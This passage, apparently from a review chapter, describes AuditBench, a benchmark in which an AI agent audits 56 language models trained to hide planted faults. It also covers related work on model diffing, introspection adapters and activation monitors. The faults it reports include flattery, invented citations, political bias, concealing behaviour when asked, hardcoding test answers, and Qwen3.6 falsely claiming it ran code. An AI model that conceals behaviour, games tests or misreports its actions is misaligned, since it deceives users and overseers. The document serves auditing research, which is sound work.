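The fraud and X-ray trials measured usefulness directly, but each relied on a handful of professionals, so they are hard to repeat for a new explanation method. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces the professionals with an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and can repeat it thousands of times. Like an annotated benchmark, AuditBench has a fixed test set with known answers. Its common metric is how often the agent completes the task with a given set of tools.

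The task is alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Explanations of the model's internals are one of several kinds of evidence an investigator can use, and an alternative to simply asking the model questions.

### Fifty-six models with known faults

The test items are 56 language models that the researchers trained to each have one of 14 unwanted behaviours. Some flatter every user. Others invent citations about AI safety, favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work. The models rarely admit to the behaviour when asked. Each model's annotation is a short description of its behaviour. The researchers confirmed that all 56 models show their behaviour more strongly than the original model, Llama 3.3 70B.

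Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model received stronger training than the other against admitting the behaviour.

The agent works with one of 13 tool sets. The first is ordinary chat, which is also part of all the others. Seven add another way of questioning the model from outside, and five add a tool that reads or changes its activations:

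- a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that isolated variables no better than single neurons on MIB;
- the logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into provisional next-word predictions;
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words;
- two versions of steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations to change the model's answers.

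### Sixteen runs, ten guesses and a judge

The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses about the behaviour. A judge, which is another language model, compares the guesses with the true description and accepts the run if any of the ten is right. The agent makes 16 runs per model with each tool set, or 896 runs in total:

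Success rate = accepted runs / (56 × 16)

Ordinary chat is the baseline, so a tool's usefulness is its success rate minus the rate for chat alone.

| Tool set | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Outside | 35.5% |
| Three questioning techniques, with automatic batches of prompts | Outside | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without batches | Outside | 34.5% to 35.0% |
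| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | Outside | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Inside | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the answers at once. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, even though they gave the agent the same kind of access to the model.

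Internal tools helped mainly on the easier models, those with weaker training against admitting the behaviour. On the document-trained models in this group, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat, but on the conversation-trained ones they made almost no difference. On models with stronger training, they did worse than chat, by 3.5 points for the document-trained models and 3.8 for the conversation-trained ones. Over all 56 models, the five tools averaged within half a point of chat. Honesty steering accounts for much of that poor result, and the other four tools averaged about three points above chat.

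The best tool also scored unevenly. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained half. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the tool has the model continue plain text, which resembles the documents used to train the first two groups. Its first place may therefore depend on how the researchers built the models.

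The 16 repetitions make each model's score fairly stable, but with only 14 behaviours, a single one can greatly affect a tool's overall rate. On one model that criticises AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 15 with the best tool. A change of that size on all four versions of one behaviour would raise a tool's overall rate by about six points, which is more than the gap between first and second place.

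### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a tool's outputs in a single prompt and made ten guesses. In the other, a judge that knew the true behaviour decided whether at least 10% of the outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools that produced accurate evidence in these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes, each with a likely counterpart in human users.

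Agents often fail to use a good tool. Agents given the plain version of text completion, the technique behind the best tool, never tried it in two-thirds of runs. They succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the batch version reliably revealed in document-trained models. A busy analyst might also not use a tool that took effort to operate. Most of the human experiments could not detect this problem because they always showed participants the heatmap or bar chart.

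Noisy tools also distract agents from questions that would have worked. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as when it had only chat, and in half of the runs with summaries it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri. With the summaries, the agent identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering distracted agents in a different way, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

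People can be misled in a similar way, as when lay users who saw explanations accepted more of the wrong dog-breed labels. But someone who uses a tool every day may learn that its leads are usually false. The agent can't learn this from one audit to the next because its runs are separate.

The third cause is that agents have difficulty getting from evidence to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a relevant clue, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery.

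People had the same difficulty in the experiment with artificial curves, where most did not name the AI's pattern even with perfect heatmaps. A human auditor might do better on the programming example, since an experienced programmer would probably think of cheating on tests as an explanation, but that advantage depends on the auditor knowing the subject.

Part of the gap comes from differences between the tests. For several outside tools, the standalone tests used prompts that researchers had written to bring out hidden behaviour, while the agent had to write its own. A judge that knows the answer also has an easier job than an investigator that doesn't. The gap still matters in practice, because a real auditor has neither the prepared prompts nor the answer.

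### What the ranking depends on

Every result above comes from one investigator model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the choice of interface may matter less as agents become more capable, but they did not test a stronger agent. The ranking could plausibly change if they did. A stronger agent might write its own varied prompts, which would reduce the advantage of the batch tools. It might also ignore false confessions and make better use of a list of autoencoder features. Haiku 4.5 is more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what current agents could do with the same tools.

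The comparison also gives the batch tools extra resources, because the 25,000-token limit excludes tool outputs, including the helper model's prompts and the answers to them. An agent that calls a batch tool once can see 100 answers, while an agent with the plain version has to use its own tokens on every question. The result shows that the complete batch tool is more useful, but not how much of the gain comes from better prompts and how much from more prompts.

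Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models and also counted those 12 in the final scores. All 12 had the weaker training against admitting their behaviour, and the gains from the internal tools later appeared on models of this kind. The paper's main example of a useful autoencoder comes from one of the 12, the document-trained model that criticises AI regulation. On that model, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, 1 with chat and 14 with activation oracles. Leaving out the development models would give a fairer estimate.

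Allowing ten guesses is lenient. An agent that skipped the investigation and always submitted the same ten common faults, including flattery, self-promotion and deference to users, would correctly identify 3 of the 14 behaviours (21%), close to the score for honesty steering. None of the 13 tool sets is a control of this kind. The test also has no faultless models, so false alarms don't lower a tool's score, although a real auditor would have to check each one.

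### Planted and natural behaviours

Because the researchers planted each behaviour through narrow additional training, the models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults emerged by accident, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. In *Diff Mining* (2026), Kocher, West and colleagues cite the stronger argument that such models are unrealistically easy to detect and therefore make poor benchmarks. They also tested mixing unrelated text into the training data, which makes the planted subject less conspicuous.

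Their method compares a model's next-word scores before and after the additional training and lists the words that gained most. A GPT-5 agent then tried to identify the subject of the training, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The agent did better with this list than with the results of a method that compares activations, regardless of the share of unrelated text. Here, with a different investigator, a method based on outputs beat an internal one, though the task was easier than finding a rare behaviour.

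Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 tended to express apparent distress in long conversations, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 tended to claim that it had run code when it had not. The researchers briefly trained a small random share of each model's adjustable parameters on examples of the behaviour, expecting a model to learn a behaviour faster if it already had it.

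With 5% of the parameters, Qwen3.6 reached 64% of its fully trained score for false claims about running code. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in the model. The method also distinguished seven of AuditBench's smaller models, based on Qwen 3 14B, from the unmodified version. Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven by checking how clearly each showed its behaviour.

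The results suggest that methods developed on planted behaviours can work on natural ones. But the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, so the method does not help form the hypothesis. Kane and colleagues also did not compare it with other tools in a realistic audit.

### Later tools on the same models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave AuditBench's standard agent a new tool, an introspection adapter, and tested the agent on the same 56 models. The adapter is a small set of added parameters that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The researchers trained it on hundreds of other modified models. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best internal tool from the original comparison.

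The adapter's lead is uncertain because the benchmark has changed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in the data used for the stronger training made some models write the user's next message as well as their own. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. Shenoy and colleagues probably used the earlier version, because the 53% for the next-best tool does not match the 58.0% in the corrected results. An earlier summary by Sheshadri and colleagues gives a slightly different figure for ordinary chat, about 37%.

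Adapters often describe behaviours a model does not have, which Shenoy and colleagues list as a limitation. AuditBench's scoring largely hides this fault, because nine wrong guesses do not lower the score if the tenth is right.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested two ways of comparing a modified model with a reference version. One uses the differences between the models' parameters, and the other uses their next-word scores. The first greatly improved on earlier methods for models trained on documents but stayed close to the baseline for those trained on conversations. The second performed about as well without access to the model's internals. The gap between the two kinds of training therefore remains with the new methods, and an average over all 56 models would hide it.

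Internal tools have done better on a different benchmark, in which an agent investigates one deliberately misaligned model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. Agents given these text descriptions outperformed the baselines. This may be because readable sentences suit an agent better than lists of features, but the benchmarks differ too much to tell.

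Outside tools could also become less effective as models change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now focuses on safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months, and less on fully explaining how models work. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. AuditBench's main results come from a model released in 2024, so they do not show how the two kinds of tool compare on models that do more unwritten reasoning.

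### An agent in place of a person

Sheshadri and colleagues designed the agent to work like a thoughtful human investigator. Unlike a person, it can audit the same model again with a different tool without remembering the answer.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an earlier project, asked an agent to uncover one model's hidden goal, a task that four human research teams had already attempted. Three of the teams had succeeded, whereas the agent succeeded in only 13% of its runs, partly because it fixated on early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The comparison with people is rough, because four teams are too few for a precise success rate and a team working for days is hardly equivalent to one agent run. Still, an agent's difficulty with a tool is only weak evidence that a skilled team would struggle with it too.

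Sometimes, however, the agent is the intended user rather than a stand-in for one. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic was already using such agents to help audit its own models. For that use, AuditBench is close to an application-grounded evaluation, although its faults are planted. If the intended user is a person, agent runs could narrow 13 tool sets down to a few, which a smaller trial could then test with human auditors.
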